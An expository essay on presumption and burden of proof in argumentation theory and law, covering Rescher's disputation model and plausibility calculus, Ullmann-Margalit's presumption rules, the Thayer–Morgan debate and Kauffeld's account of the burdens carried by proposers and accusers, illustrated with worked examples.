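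### A disputation in eight moves

Rescher gives the disputants a small set of moves. A *categorical assertion* states that something is so, and only the proponent can make one. The opponent instead makes *cautious assertions* of the form "for all you have shown, this is so". Either can make a *provisoed assertion*, written P/Q, which means that P ordinarily holds provided that Q does. The speaker must also assert Q, categorically if she is the proponent and cautiously if she is the opponent. A *distinction* answers a provisoed assertion by adding a further circumstance, R, in which Q no longer supports P.

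Suppose Ruth, the proponent, and Owen, the opponent, disagree about the age of a village bridge.

| Move | What the speaker says | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruth, categorical assertion | The bridge dates from 1782. | Owen, but a bare challenge is enough |
| 2. Owen, cautious assertion | For all you have shown, it doesn't. | Ruth |
| 3. Ruth, provisoed assertion | A bridge ordinarily dates from the year on its keystone, and this keystone has 1782 on it. | Owen |
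| 4. Owen, distinction | Not if the keystone came from an older building, and for all you have shown, this one did. | Ruth |
| 5. Ruth, provisoed assertion | A keystone that fits its arch exactly ordinarily did not come from another building, and this one fits exactly. | Owen |
| 6. Owen, cautious assertion | For all you have shown, it doesn't fit exactly. | Ruth |
| 7. Ruth, provisoed assertion | A surveyor's measurements are ordinarily right, and a surveyor who measured the joints in March found an exact fit. | Owen |
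| 8. Owen | He has no answer. | Nobody, and Ruth's claim stands |

Ruth would have lost if the dispute had stopped after move 4 or move 6, but she was ahead after moves 3 and 5. She had the probative burden throughout, and Owen never had to show when the bridge was actually built.

In move 4, Owen accepts that the keystone has 1782 on it but denies that this settles the bridge's age. In *The Dialectic of Second-Order Distinctions*, Goodwin (1992) describes a distinction as a "yes but" and argues that it works only if the "but" has more evidential weight than the "yes". Owen's "but" is that the stone may have come from elsewhere, which would make its date irrelevant, but he has no evidence that it did.

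Rescher makes one assumption that favours Ruth. Walton (1992) points out in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning* that Rescher treats provisoed assertions as always correct, to avoid complications that Rescher says do not matter for his purposes. So Owen can claim that this bridge is an exception, but he cannot deny that keystones ordinarily date bridges. In a real argument he might well want to deny this, because masons sometimes carved the date of a repair.

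Owen also has an advantage, because he doesn't have to support his cautious assertions. After move 7 he could have said that, for all Ruth had shown, the surveyor's tape had stretched, and after her next answer he could have raised another possibility. The determiner cannot tell from the moves alone when Ruth has done enough.

### What makes a claim plausible

Rescher relies on plausibility for that. One consideration is the standing of the source, so the surveyor's word about the joints counts for more than that of someone who once walked over the bridge. Another is what normally happens, and masons normally cut a keystone for the arch it sits in. Simplicity also favors Ruth's view, since it explains both the date and the fit by one event, while Owen's also requires an older building, its demolition, and a stone from it that happened to be the right shape. Uniformity would help Ruth if the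 other bridges on the road dated from the 1780s.

These considerations can conflict. In an example that Goodwin takes from Rescher, someone claims on the direct evidence of her senses that this is a human hand, and her opponent replies that the senses are often deceptive. Goodwin reads the reply as changing the standard from directness to consistency. The first speaker can answer that the senses are usually reliable at arm's length, and then the two have to settle which standard matters more here. Rescher thinks presumptions can also be settled without appeal to plausibility, as when the parties to a formal disputation agree on them beforehand.

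Whately gave prevailing opinion a presumption because it prevailed. Rescher counts common knowledge as a source, so a prevailing opinion has a presumption to the extent that people are usually right about that kind of thing. This explains why Whately's presumption often seems reasonable, but it also limits that presumption. For example, a town's opinion of when the market opens deserves more weight than its opinion of what causes arthritis.

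### Three sources that cannot all be right

Rescher also rates each source's reliability between 0 and 1, and a claim takes its plausibility from its source. Suppose people on an island want to know whether the post has come. The harbourmaster, rated 0.8, says that the ferry sailed this morning (p). A deckhand, rated 0.6, says that if the ferry sailed, the post has come (if p then q). A neighbour, rated 0.3, says that the post has not come (not-q).

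Any two of these statements are consistent, but all three together are not, because the first two imply q, that the post has come. The islanders therefore have to reject one. The harbourmaster's claim has a plausibility of 0.8, the deckhand's 0.6 and the neighbour's 0.3, so they reject the neighbour's. Under Rescher's *consequence condition*, whatever follows from a consistent set of claims is at least as plausible as the least plausible of them, which here is 0.6. Nothing else supports q, so the islanders presume at 0.6 that the post has come. The neighbour then has to answer, which she could do by showing that the ferry sailed without its mailbags.

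The numbers cannot be probabilities, although they look like them. If the post has come, the deckhand's conditional is true whether or not the ferry sailed, so q can be at most as probable as the conditional. If the conditional had a probability of 0.6, the neighbour's claim, not-q, would need at least 0.4, but it is rated only 0.3. This breaks none of Rescher's rules, because his numbers rank claims by who vouches for them. If the ratings had been 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the islanders would have reached the same conclusion, but with a rating of 0.5.

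Agreement between sources also works differently. Welch (2017) explains in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty* that a claim supported by three sources rated 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 normally gets 0.7, the rating of the best source. So nine more neighbours, each rated 0.3, could say that no post had come, and the result would not change. That is sensible if they are repeating the first neighbour, but ten people who had separately checked the post office would normally be more convincing than one.

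Walton gives two counterexamples to the consequence condition. There may be good evidence that Jones is under five feet tall, and other good evidence that Jones is an All-Star forward for the Los Angeles Lakers, but it is hard to believe both. The claim that two tosses of a coin will both come up heads should also be less plausible than the claim that the first will, but the condition makes them equally plausible.

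Rescher can answer the basketball example. He requires the claims in a set to fit with certain basic facts as well as with each other, and a five-foot star forward does not fit with what we know about basketball. Walton complains that Rescher never specifies these facts. The coin example is harder, because a coin can land heads twice in a row. Rescher could say that no source vouches for either claim, so neither deserves much plausibility.

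But suppose a proofreader rated 0.9 declares each page of a 300-page book free of errors. Her claims are compatible and she vouches for all of them, so the claim that the whole book is free of errors also gets at least 0.9, which few publishers would believe. The rule is reasonable for an argument with two or three premises, and Walton defends the idea behind it because a critic who wants to resist a conclusion will attack the weakest premise. It rates the conclusion too highly when there are many premises and each could fail separately.

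The method of calculating plausibility can also determine who has the burden. Walton describes expert systems, computer programs that give advice from stored specialist knowledge, in which a rule that allows exceptions has its own confidence factor. These programs multiply that factor by the plausibility of the weakest premise. On the island, q would then get 0.6 times 0.8, or 0.48. If the neighbour's claim were rated 0.5, multiplying would put it slightly ahead, while Rescher's method would still reject it and presume q at 0.6. Multiplying is the better choice if the deckhand meant only that the post usually comes on the ferry.

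### Claims that need no argument

Ruth supported each of her claims with another, but she could not have done so forever. In 1988, Rescher distinguished two kinds of justification. *Discursive* justification supports a claim with evidence that has already been justified. A claim with *presumptive* justification needs no earlier grounds and stands from the start unless something counts against it. If Ruth sees the date on the keystone, she may accept that it is there without first proving that her eyes work.

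Someone might reply that eyesight is fallible, so she ought to suspend judgment. Bodlović (2022), in *Presumptions in argumentation*, reconstructs Rescher's answer as a comparison of two policies. People who never trust their senses avoid the false beliefs that come from them, but lose all the true ones too. People who trust their senses until something goes wrong make some mistakes and learn a great deal. The second policy is better, though Bodlović notes that it is better only because eyesight is usually reliable. So the practical argument still depends on a judgment about how reliable the source is.

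Rescher compares this kind of justification to the presumption of innocence. Both hold until someone defeats them, but a court presumes innocence even when guilt is more plausible. Rescher's presumption is much closer to a judgment about what is true, so a claim loses it when a change in the evidence makes another claim more plausible.

This also means that plausibility does not settle ties. Bodlović considers a dispute that ends with equally strong arguments on both sides, and holds that if the parties wanted to find the more convincing view, they should call it a draw and suspend judgment. Historians can do this with the bridge, but the judge in a debate about school lunches has to choose. If the two policies are equally likely to do good, Rescher's account gives the judge no reason to favour either.

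A plausible claim does not always put a heavy burden on its critics. In *What determines the strength of practical and cognitive presumptions?*, Bodlović argues that the strength of the presumption in favor of such a claim depends on how plausible the claim is, which need not match how hard it is to rebut. For example, it is very plausible that the library is open on a Tuesday afternoon, but if it is closed, anyone can find that out by walking over and trying the door.

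### When the parties trust different sources

James Freeman, in his 2005 book *Acceptable Premises*, used presumption to explain when an arguer may start from a premise without supporting it. According to Godden and Walton, he holds that there is a presumption for a claim when a suitable source vouches for it, and that anyone who refuses to concede the claim must then argue against it. The source may be a person's own faculties, such as the senses and memory, or something external, such as experts, common knowledge and people one trusts. He also includes considerations like simplicity and normality. Unlike a court, an ordinary arguer cannot create a presumption by decree, so Freeman requires the source to be good enough to justify one.

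His later *Factors for Evaluating Presumptions and Presumptive Inferences* (2019) covers the step from premise to conclusion. An inference is presumptive if its *warrant*, the general rule that licenses it, transfers the presumption from the premises to the conclusion. A warrant linking two observable properties is stronger when people have better evidence that the two always go together. Owen can then ask how often the date on a keystone is the date of the bridge, which Rescher's simplification did not allow.

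Neither account works as well when people disagree about which sources are good. Suppose an islander, Ben, thinks the harbourmaster lies to protect his crew, and rates him 0.2. He rates the neighbour 0.7, because she lives opposite the post office, and agrees with the others about the deckhand. Ben then rejects the harbourmaster's claim and concludes, with a plausibility of 0.6, that the ferry never sailed. Ben and the others have all followed Rescher's method exactly, but each side thinks the other has to reply.

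This is not a serious problem on an island, because Ben and the others can go to the post office, or compare the harbourmaster's past reports with the passengers' tickets. If they trust the tickets, they can settle whether the harbourmaster is reliable. For Rescher, rational discussion presupposes a shared procedure for assessing plausibility. In a formal disputation the determiner can also decide how reliable the sources are, but most arguments have no determiner.

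Sometimes the two sides also disagree about nearly every source that could settle their dispute. Bodlović imagines an argument between Diane, who says the Earth is a globe, and Steve, who thinks it is a disc and that the government fabricated the evidence. Steve rejects Diane's best evidence, which is scientific. Bodlović thinks Steve should at least explain why, so that Diane knows what she has to attack. She might then use the same kind of reasoning against him, suggesting that the government invented the flat-Earth theory to distract people from an unpopular law. Bodlović admits that this is hardly a model of rationality, but it may be the only sort of argument Steve will listen to.

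On Freeman's view, Diane still has the presumption, because scientists are a suitable source whether or not Steve thinks so. A bystander can use this to decide whom to believe, but it gives Steve no reason he would accept for arguing first, since he could make the same demand on behalf of his own sources. Bodlović leaves open whether considerations such as the truth of Diane's view should still commit Steve to it if their arguments end in a draw. Diane might do better to show Steve a ship's hull disappearing before its mast, since he presumably trusts his own eyes.

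## Presumptions as rules for deciding under doubt, in law and in practice

A court that hears a claim on a missing man's life insurance has to order payment or refuse it, and either way it acts on an answer to whether he is dead. Historians who disagree about the age of a bridge, by contrast, can leave the question open. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "On Presumption" (1983) is about people who, like the court, have to act when the right action depends on a fact they can't establish. In her account, a presumption is a rule that gives them an answer to act on.

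She writes the rule as Pres(P, Q), where P is the *presumption-raising fact* and Q is the *presumed fact*. Godden and Walton lay out the inference in three lines:

1. Pres(P, Q): P raises the presumption that Q.
2. P is the case.
3. Therefore, there is a presumption that Q.

Under a presumption rule, people proceed as if a claim, Q, were true unless or until they have sufficient reason to believe that it isn't. Matida (2016), in *El derecho como punto de partida al concepto filosófico de presunción*, quotes Ullmann-Margalit's remark that the rule "neither requires nor entitles one to believe that q".

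### Seven years without news

Suppose Alun Pryce left home in 2017 and nobody has heard from him since. In 2025 his wife Carys claims on his life insurance. At common law, the raising fact is an unexplained absence of seven years or more without news, and the presumed fact is that Alun is dead. Under the rebuttal clause, the court treats him as dead unless it has sufficient reason to think he is alive.

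Carys has to prove Alun's absence, perhaps by calling his sister and his former employer to testify that they never heard from him. If the insurer offers nothing in reply, the court must treat Alun as dead, even if the judge suspects that he is living in Spain under another name. The insurer can't rebut the presumption by pointing out that nobody has found a body. Ullmann-Margalit calls this an asymmetry because a lack of evidence about the presumed fact can trigger a presumption, but only evidence can remove it.

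The rule binds only people who have to make a decision that depends on whether Alun is dead, so an old schoolfriend who wonders what became of him can keep an open mind.

In *Presunciones*, Mendonca explains how a judge can obey such a rule without believing its conclusion. People can't choose their beliefs, because nobody can decide to believe something false, but they can choose to use a proposition as a premise, which Mendonca calls *accepting* it. Acceptance can vary with context. The judge may accept that Alun is dead for the purposes of the insurance claim, while a police officer with a warrant for his arrest keeps looking for him.

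Legislatures have adopted the rule in different forms. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, notes that the United Kingdom codified it by statute in 2013 and Ireland did so in 2019, while the United States leaves it to the states. According to Matida, seven years is not long enough in Brazil.

### Why presume one thing and not its opposite

A rule that presumed every missing person to be alive would also have let the court decide Carys's case, so the need for a decision does not settle which presumption to adopt. Ullmann-Margalit therefore identifies three further kinds of grounds for choosing a presumption, which can combine in one rule.

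One basis for a legal presumption is what is usually true. Most people who have been missing for seven years without a word are probably dead, so a court that presumes death will make fewer mistakes than one that presumes life. The presumption also means the parties do not have to prove the death directly, which may be impossible.

Another ground for a presumption is which mistake would be worse. The presumption of innocence rests on this ground, as did Trajan's reasoning about condemning the innocent. Ullmann-Margalit thinks it the most important of the three, and it can justify presuming something unlikely. She holds that probability is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a presumption. If the only reason to presume death after seven years' absence were that death is likely, lawmakers could let judges take that into account case by case. They set a rule in advance because they would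 rather have judges make one kind of mistake than the other.

This helps to explain why countries can choose different periods for the same presumption. If a court treats a living man as dead, his house may be sold in his absence, and if it treats a dead man as living, his widow may be unable to settle his affairs. Lawmakers who worry more about the widow have a reason to shorten the period. Probability alone would not favour a single period for everyone, since a sailor who fell overboard in a storm is probably dead within the day, while a man who ran away from his creditors may well be alive ten years later.

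The last ground is procedural and concerns which starting point will "help the game along best", a phrase of hers that Matida quotes. Her example is a passenger injured on a railway. The law presumes that the company was negligent, although most companies may well be careful. The company has the maintenance records and employs the driver, so it can usually explain what happened, while the passenger may know only that the carriage left the rails. If the law presumed that the company had been careful, the company could keep its records to itself. Roman jurists reasoned similarly when they put the burden on the person best placed to find the evidence.

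The case for a presumption can weaken when the presumed fact becomes possible to check. Matida points out that the presumption that a husband is the father of his wife's child gave children a stable social position when nobody could test paternity. A DNA test can now settle the fact. Stability may still be a reason for the rule, but courts can no longer defend it on the ground that paternity can't be tested.

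### Conclusive and rebuttable presumptions

Ullmann-Margalit's rebuttal clause excludes some rules that lawyers call presumptions. A *conclusive* presumption, or presumption *iuris et de iure*, holds whatever evidence the other side offers. Common-law courts presumed that a child under seven could not commit a felony, even if a prosecutor could show that a particular six-year-old understood what he was doing. A *rebuttable* presumption, or presumption *iuris tantum*, gives way to sufficient evidence. *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* (2006) explains that courts that can strike down statutes presume them constitutional only rebuttably, because a conclusive presumption would leave them nothing to review.

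Godden and Walton suggest that conclusive presumptions set the burden of proof for a whole dispute. That seems too weak, because a burden of proof can be discharged, and no prosecutor could overcome the conclusive presumption that young children cannot commit crimes. That rule is better described as part of the criminal law, which exempts them.

### What the other side has to do: Thayer and Morgan

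Lawyers have argued for more than a century about what a party must do to overcome a rebuttable presumption. James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard professor writing in 1889, thought the party had only to produce evidence against the presumed fact. Edmund Morgan, who taught at Harvard after him, thought the party had to persuade the court that the fact was false.

Suppose Carys has proved that Alun has been absent for eight years, and the insurer calls a witness who says she saw him in Lisbon in 2023. As the claimant, Carys began with the burden of persuading the jury that he was dead.

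| What happens at the trial | Thayer | Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer offers no evidence that Alun is alive | Carys wins | Carys wins |
| The insurer calls the witness, and the jury does not believe her | The jury considers the eight years of silence and may find for either side | Carys wins |
| The witness leaves the jury thinking that life and death are equally likely | Carys loses | Carys wins |
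| The witness persuades the jury that Alun is probably alive | Carys loses | Carys loses |

On Thayer's view, the presumption disappears once the insurer has produced enough evidence for a jury to find that Alun is alive. Lawyers compare it to a bursting bubble. The eight years of silence still count as evidence of death, but Carys has to persuade the jury with it, and she loses if the jurors are undecided. Thayer reasons, in the passage Matida quotes, that the law has no rules for conducting "the logical process". A presumption temporarily gives one fact the legal effect of another, so the court need not work out what follows from the first. When there is evidence on both sides, the jury can reason about it in the ordinary way.

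Morgan thought this made presumptions too weak. If lawmakers had a good reason to create the rule, the insurer should not be able to cancel it with a witness nobody believes. A defender of Thayer can reply that Carys is the one asking for money, and that the rule has served its purpose if it has made the insurer disclose what it knows.

The reply is stronger for some presumptions than for others, and Ullmann-Margalit's grounds help show which. A presumption meant only to get the railway's records into court has served its purpose once the railway hands them over. But a presumption that expresses a preference between two mistakes matters most when the jury is undecided, and on Thayer's view it no longer applies by then. California's Evidence Code makes much the same distinction. Its presumption that a properly posted letter arrived, which serves only to make trials easier, shifts the burden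 of producing evidence, while its presumption that a person not heard from in five years is dead also shifts the burden of proof.

Federal courts in the United States follow Thayer on the burden of persuasion in most civil cases. Unless a federal statute provides otherwise, Federal Rule of Evidence 301 requires the party a presumption works against to produce evidence to rebut it, but leaves the burden of persuasion with the party who already had it. The Supreme Court's draft of the rule had followed Morgan, and Congress changed it before the rules took effect in 1975. Where state law governs a claim, as it usually does with life insurance, Rule 302 requires a federal court to follow that state's law on what the presumption does, so Carys might win in one state and lose in another on the same evidence.

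### Hansen's syllogism

Argumentation theorists have borrowed the rule but have had to decide how much of its legal setting to keep. In a 2003 paper that Godden and Walton discuss, Hans Hansen proposed that all presumptions come from inferences like this one:

- Everyone accused of a crime is to be presumed innocent until proven guilty.
- Olsen has been accused of a crime.
- Therefore, there is a presumption that Olsen is innocent.

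The major premise is a presumption rule, and the minor premise states what Hansen calls the *antecedent fact*, which corresponds to Ullmann-Margalit's P. Hansen credits the idea to Whately. Godden and Walton doubt this, because Whately seems to have thought of a presumption as an attitude.

Matida's objection to Ullmann-Margalit also applies to Hansen's example. Carys has to prove the absence before the presumption of death helps her, but an accused person has nothing to prove before the presumption of innocence applies. Matida concludes that some presumptions have no raising fact, and cites the presumption that statutes are constitutional as another example. Hansen could answer that the accusation is the raising fact, but the trial itself establishes the accusation, so nobody will dispute it. An opponent of Carys's claim can attack either the absence or the death, whereas a prosecutor can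 only attack Olsen's innocence. The syllogism hides this difference because it has the same form in both cases.

Godden and Walton raise the more serious problem that the syllogism does not justify its major premise. In the dispute over Kavanaugh's nomination, one senator could have started from the rule that anyone accused is presumed innocent, and another from the rule that a nominee for high office is presumed unsuitable while a serious accusation remains unanswered. Both could have reasoned validly to their conclusions.

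### Four questions about any presumption

Godden and Walton compare theories of presumption by their accounts of its nature, function, foundation and force. They define a presumption as a status that puts the burden on whoever would reject a claim, which covers its nature and function. Its foundation may be a fact about what usually happens, a moral preference, a social obligation or a practical need, and they see no reason to insist on a single kind. Its force should depend on its foundation, so that the stronger the grounds for a presumption, the more evidence it takes to defeat it.

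They also separate the ways of challenging a presumption, because the burden is not the same in each. Carys's insurer could try all of them:

- It could deny the raising fact, by claiming that Alun telephoned his sister in 2022. Carys still has to prove that there was no news of him.
- It could attack the rule, by arguing that seven years is too short now that people can disappear abroad so easily. Whoever relies on a rule has to defend it, although in court Carys can simply cite the law.
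- It could claim an exception, for instance that Alun was wanted for fraud and had every reason to stay silent. Here the insurer has the burden.
- It could attack the presumed fact directly, with a recent photograph of Alun, and again the burden is the insurer's.

If one of these attacks succeeds, the presumption fails, but that does not show that Alun is alive. Whether he is dead must then be settled by ordinary argument, in which any evidence that survives the attack keeps its weight. Like Thayer, Godden and Walton therefore think that a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production. This view fits the presumption of death in federal courts better than it fits the presumption of innocence, the example most people would give first, which survives a prima facie case from the prosecution.

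Theorists also disagree about how broadly to use the word "presumption". Godden and Walton count any defeasible case for a claim as a source of presumption, and they treat rules that depend on a need to act as a special class. Macagno and Walton (2012), in *Presumptions in Legal Argumentation*, reserve the term for cases in which the available evidence falls short of the standard of proof and a generally accepted rule fills the gap. The generalization that birds fly is defeasible, but on their view that alone doesn't make it a presumption. They discuss a Dutch rule, taken from Prakken and Sartor. A man who sues over damage to his bicycle has to prove that he owns it. If he can't find the receipt, he can show that he possesses it, and the court will then presume ownership.

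David Godden returned to the subject in 2017, in a paper on "presumably" as a modal qualifier, a word that marks how far a speaker stands behind a claim. He argued that such words help people manage *epistemic risk*, the risk of going wrong in what they accept. "Probably" and "presumably" signal different risks, so he criticised theories that define presumption in terms of other qualifiers. For example, if a court presumes that Alun is dead, Carys may sell his house, and the buyer may extend it. "Presumably" belongs on each later conclusion that depends on his death. If a cousin drops the word and enters "died 2017" in the family tree, readers will assume that somebody had evidence he died that year, when all anybody knew was that he had stopped writing.

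### Rules that nobody issued

Courts and legislatures made the rule about missing persons. The legal theorist Aguilo distinguishes "it must be presumed", which states a rule of this kind, from "it is presumable", which people say when they infer something from signs. Outside the law, a supposed presumption might be only a reasonable guess.

Crummey gives an example of a presumption that is more than a guess. If a friend fails to turn up for coffee, you should presume that she forgot, not that she set out to humiliate you. Forgetting is usually the likelier explanation. But even if you quarrelled last week and now think the chances are about even, you have good reason to send a friendly message instead of an angry one, since a false accusation could end the friendship, while a mistaken kindness would do little harm. So Ullmann-Margalit's ground, that one mistake can be worse than the other,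 can support a rule that no institution enforces and that you follow because you accept the reason for it.

In a similar example from Bodlović, Anne is about to leave home and the chance of rain is 50 per cent. She presumes that it will rain and takes an umbrella, because she would rather carry it needlessly than get soaked. If she learns that the forecast was an April Fool's joke, she loses her evidence about the weather, but she still has a reason to take the umbrella because she doesn't know whether it will rain.

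The case is harder when Jim wants to leave the umbrella behind. Bodlović imagines that Jim has to show that rain is less than 40 per cent likely, so 41 per cent would not be enough. But in their hallway nobody has the authority to set that figure. If Jim minds carrying things more than getting wet, he would choose another figure, or presume that it will stay dry. Mendonca argues that, in law, a statement that there is a presumption is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies the system of norms it belongs to. The same applies here, so when Anne announces a presumption of rain, Jim can ask whose rule it is.

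Godden and Walton reply that the parties must either agree on their presumption rules at the start or stop and argue about the rule. In that argument, Anne would have to defend the rule because she relies on it, and she couldn't use the presumption to avoid doing so.

*Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability* reproduces a passage from 2000 in which Ullmann-Margalit defends a presumption in favour of having as much information as possible before acting. She argues that following it will bring better results in the long run than following the opposite presumption. Anne could defend her own presumption in the same way, by pointing out that carrying an umbrella on every doubtful day takes a little effort, while going without will mean several soakings a year. Jim may agree and still prefer the soakings. With umbrellas that doesn't matter, because each of them can follow a different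 rule. But if they are choosing between a garden and a hall for their wedding party, they have to make one decision together, and Anne's presumption gives Jim no reason to accept the hall unless he also thinks that a wet party would be worse than a stuffy one.

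## Kauffeld: the burden comes from proposing and accusing

Jim can refuse Anne's presumption about the weather because nobody with authority over him imposed it. Fred Kauffeld, an American scholar of rhetoric, looked for burdens that people can't refuse in this way because they have taken them on themselves. In his account, proposing a plan or accusing a neighbour obliges the speaker to give reasons, even without a court or debate judge to require them.

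Kauffeld thought argumentation theorists had gone wrong by starting from the law. In *Presumptions and the Distribution of Argumentative Burdens* (1997), he warned against hastily applying legal presumptions to other arguments, especially arguments about what to do. People presume things all the time in ordinary conversation, which has no rules of evidence.

### Presuming that someone won't risk criticism

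Kauffeld's *The Ordinary Practice Of Presuming And Presumption With Special Attention To Veracity* (2002) therefore begins with the ordinary verb "presume". To presume something is to take it to be so because somebody will have made it so "rather than risk criticism", regret, punishment or loss of esteem. In one of his examples, a teacher takes a full letter grade off late papers and accepts no excuses. She expects her students to hand in their papers on time because they are supposed to, and because they would rather do so than lose a grade.

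An assumption differs from a presumption because people assume what nobody is likely to dispute. Kauffeld points out that we call assumptions safe or risky, whereas we call presumptions strong or weak and say that one outweighs another. If Smith knows that nobody will mind his being late, and he won't mind either, we might assume that he'll be punctual, but it would be odd to presume it.

People can also give others grounds to presume something. A man who wants to borrow a valuable tool from strangers may leave a deposit, and they can then presume he will return the tool, since he would otherwise lose his money. Kauffeld calls this a *special* presumption. A *standing* presumption needs no such step. His example is the presumption that adults look after their own affairs.

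Kauffeld uses the presumption of veracity against the legal models. Suppose Smith tells his wife that he will be home by seven. Since he says it seriously, he can expect criticism if he is lying or hasn't thought about it, so she may presume that he is making a reasonable effort to tell the truth, and therefore that he will be home by seven. On Whately's account, she would have to give a reason for rejecting this presumption, but Kauffeld thinks she would not. She can answer "No, you won't" and decline to discuss it, which may be unhelpful but breaks no duty to prove anything. Similarly, if Smith advises Jones to invest in Northwest Securities, Jones may presume that Smith has his welfare at heart, but he can also reject the advice without giving an argument.

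Burdens can also exist without a presumption on the other side. Undergraduates have to defend a position in their essays, though nobody presumes that the opposite position is right. A police officer who doubts a confession may make the suspect back it up without presuming it false. Godden and Walton accept this second point and think it only requires them to admit that presumptions are one of several things that allocate burdens. The first point is more serious for them, because they define a presumption by the burden it puts on whoever rejects it.

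### When a speaker owes reasons

Smith's wife may *need* to give reasons if she wants to convince him. Kauffeld insists that this is different from owing them, and he complains that writers on rhetoric have often used "burden of proof" for both. To tell them apart, Kauffeld (1997), in *Commentary on Thomson*, borrows an account of obligation from the philosopher G. J. Warnock. A person has an obligation to act when three conditions hold:

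1. Others will foreseeably suffer harm, or go on suffering it, if she doesn't act.
2. They are counting on her to act so as to prevent or repair that harm.
3. If she doesn't act, she will have spoken or behaved falsely.

In Kauffeld's example, a faculty member who is not a student's assigned adviser thinks the student should take Math 217, but he prefers Art 107. The first condition arguably holds, because the wrong course could harm him. The second holds only in part, since he may count on her for guidance but not for an argument about this particular course. The third fails, because if he asks what he would get out of Math 217 and she tells him to think about it, nothing she has said or done becomes false. So she doesn't owe him reasons, even though she can't persuade him without them.

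Kauffeld also doubts the rule Cronkhite relied on, that people owe evidence for whatever they assert. A teacher tells her class that she has always taken at least ten points off late papers, except in well-documented emergencies. She ought to have grounds for saying this, but if a student asks how the class can know it's true, she may reply "Believe me". A householder who tells an obnoxious guest "This is my home; you are to leave" has asserted a right, but he doesn't have to produce the deeds before the guest must go.

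### What a proposer owes

Proposing is different because the speaker is asking for the listeners' attention. Suppose Nadia wants her allotment society to buy a water tank for £900. The other members have no particular reason to spend part of their evening on her idea. To get their attention, she openly commits to defending it by giving reasons and answering doubts. They can then presume that she has something worth hearing, because she would face criticism for wasting their time if she hadn't. As Walton (2009) points out in *Commentary on Kauffeld*, they presume only that the proposal merits consideration, not that the tank is a good idea.

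All of Warnock's conditions now hold. If Nadia refuses to answer questions, the members will have wasted their time or may buy a bad tank. They are relying on her answers because she offered them in return for a hearing. If she won't give any, her offer was false.

Nadia's duty begins when she makes the proposal, before anyone has objected. She owes it only to the members she asked to consider the tank, and she discharges it by giving her reasons and addressing the doubts she undertook to address. Kauffeld holds that the dealings in which someone takes on an obligation often settle its content, so how much Nadia must do depends on what she asked for. If she only wants the committee to get a quotation, she can leave open some questions that she would have to answer before the society spent the money.

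None of this requires a presumption in favour of the existing water supply. Nadia has to defend the tank even if all the members agree that the single tap is hopeless. Whately would also put the burden on her, because she wants a change. The two accounts differ when somebody proposes to keep things as they are. If the treasurer asks the members to sign a ten-year contract for the tap, Whately would let him wait for Nadia to make her case, but on Kauffeld's view he is a proposer too and must give reasons of his own.

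However, under Kauffeld's account, a cautious member could avoid the burden by asking whether anyone has ever thought about a tank and leaving others to propose one. Kauffeld could reply that people have little reason to spend time on a hint. That is true in a short meeting, but a person with enough influence can get a hearing without offering anything in return. The account also does not settle what the society should do if Nadia and the treasurer answer every question equally well, because it covers only who owes reasons, and people have to judge the result themselves.

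### What an accuser owes

An accusation imposes duties on two people. In another of Kauffeld's examples, a woman named Smith believes that Jones has broken Aunt Maude's lamp. If he did break it, he owes the family an explanation. They will stay upset until he gives one, and they are holding back from retaliation because they are relying on him to give it. But Jones can avoid having to explain by saying that he never touched the lamp. His denial carries its own presumption of veracity, and while that presumption stands, nobody can reasonably demand to know why he broke it.

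Smith can deal with the denial by accusing Jones. To do so, she must say flatly that he broke the lamp, since saying that he *probably* did would not be an accusation. She must also let him see that she thinks it was wrong, though she needn't be certain of that, because he may have an excuse. And she must openly seek an answer from him.

By stating the charge as a fact, Smith takes responsibility for having looked into it, which creates a presumption of veracity on her side as well. Even if Jones denies the charge, he has to explain whatever made her think he did it, such as his scarf lying among the pieces. Her disapproval shows that there is a grievance to settle. The charge damages Jones's reputation, and he could refuse to explain himself to someone who had already begun to punish him. By demanding his side of the story, Smith gives him reason to presume that she means to be fair.

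Jones therefore owes Smith an answer as soon as she accuses him. He can admit the act, justify it, excuse it, or deny it and account for the scarf. Smith owes Jones a fair hearing from the beginning, but her burden of proof arises only when he denies the charge. Nadia, by contrast, had to be ready with reasons from the start. Once Jones denies the charge, Smith must give him evidence definite enough for him to answer. If he shows that he tripped over the cat, she must reduce the charge, perhaps to carelessness. She owes the evidence to Jones himself, so convincing the rest of the family behind his back doesn't discharge her duty.

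This explains why Whately's advice to deny an unsupported charge and demand proof can work, but Kauffeld thinks many people lack the skill to follow it. He therefore defends the courts' rule that the accuser always has the burden, which protects people who couldn't impose that burden themselves. He accepts legal rules in court but objects that theorists have used rules made for accusations to explain proposals.

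### The soldier who oversleeps

Godden and Walton's main objection is to Kauffeld's account of presuming. They consider a soldier who has a duty to raise the flag at dawn but tends to sleep in. They argue that on Kauffeld's account we may still presume that he will raise it, because the presumption rests on his duty and his laziness doesn't remove that duty. Evidence that he is unreliable therefore couldn't defeat the presumption. They conclude that such presumptions are more like a parent's expectation of good behaviour from a child who seldom behaves well.

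Kauffeld replied in *Presuming and Presumption in Everyday Argumentation* (2009). According to Godden's *Presumptions in argument* (2011), Kauffeld described three ways the presumption about the flag can fail. The soldier may be lazy or belligerent, he may have an excuse such as illness or the theft of the flag, or the commander may have lied about having posted an order. Kauffeld also described how people respond, for instance by telling the commander about the theft or having someone more responsible supervise the soldier. He added that he was describing how people ordinarily presume things, so anyone who rejected his account on these grounds was criticising ordinary practice.

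Commenting on the reply, Walton suggested that the two sides had different activities in mind. He and Godden were interested in whether a proposition is true, while Kauffeld's examples mostly involve people carrying out a plan together, who want to know what to do if one of them lets the others down. This describes the examples fairly, but it doesn't remove the disagreement, because people planning a ceremony also want to know whether the flag will go up.

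Godden withdrew part of the original objection, agreeing that he and Walton had gone too far in writing that Kauffeld's presumptions didn't seem defeasible. An illness or a missing order does defeat the presumption that a soldier will raise the flag, because the soldier then has no effective duty to raise it. But Godden found no explanation of why laziness should defeat the presumption, since a lazy soldier has the same duty as a keen one. The question was what people could infer, but Kauffeld had explained how they might get the flag raised.

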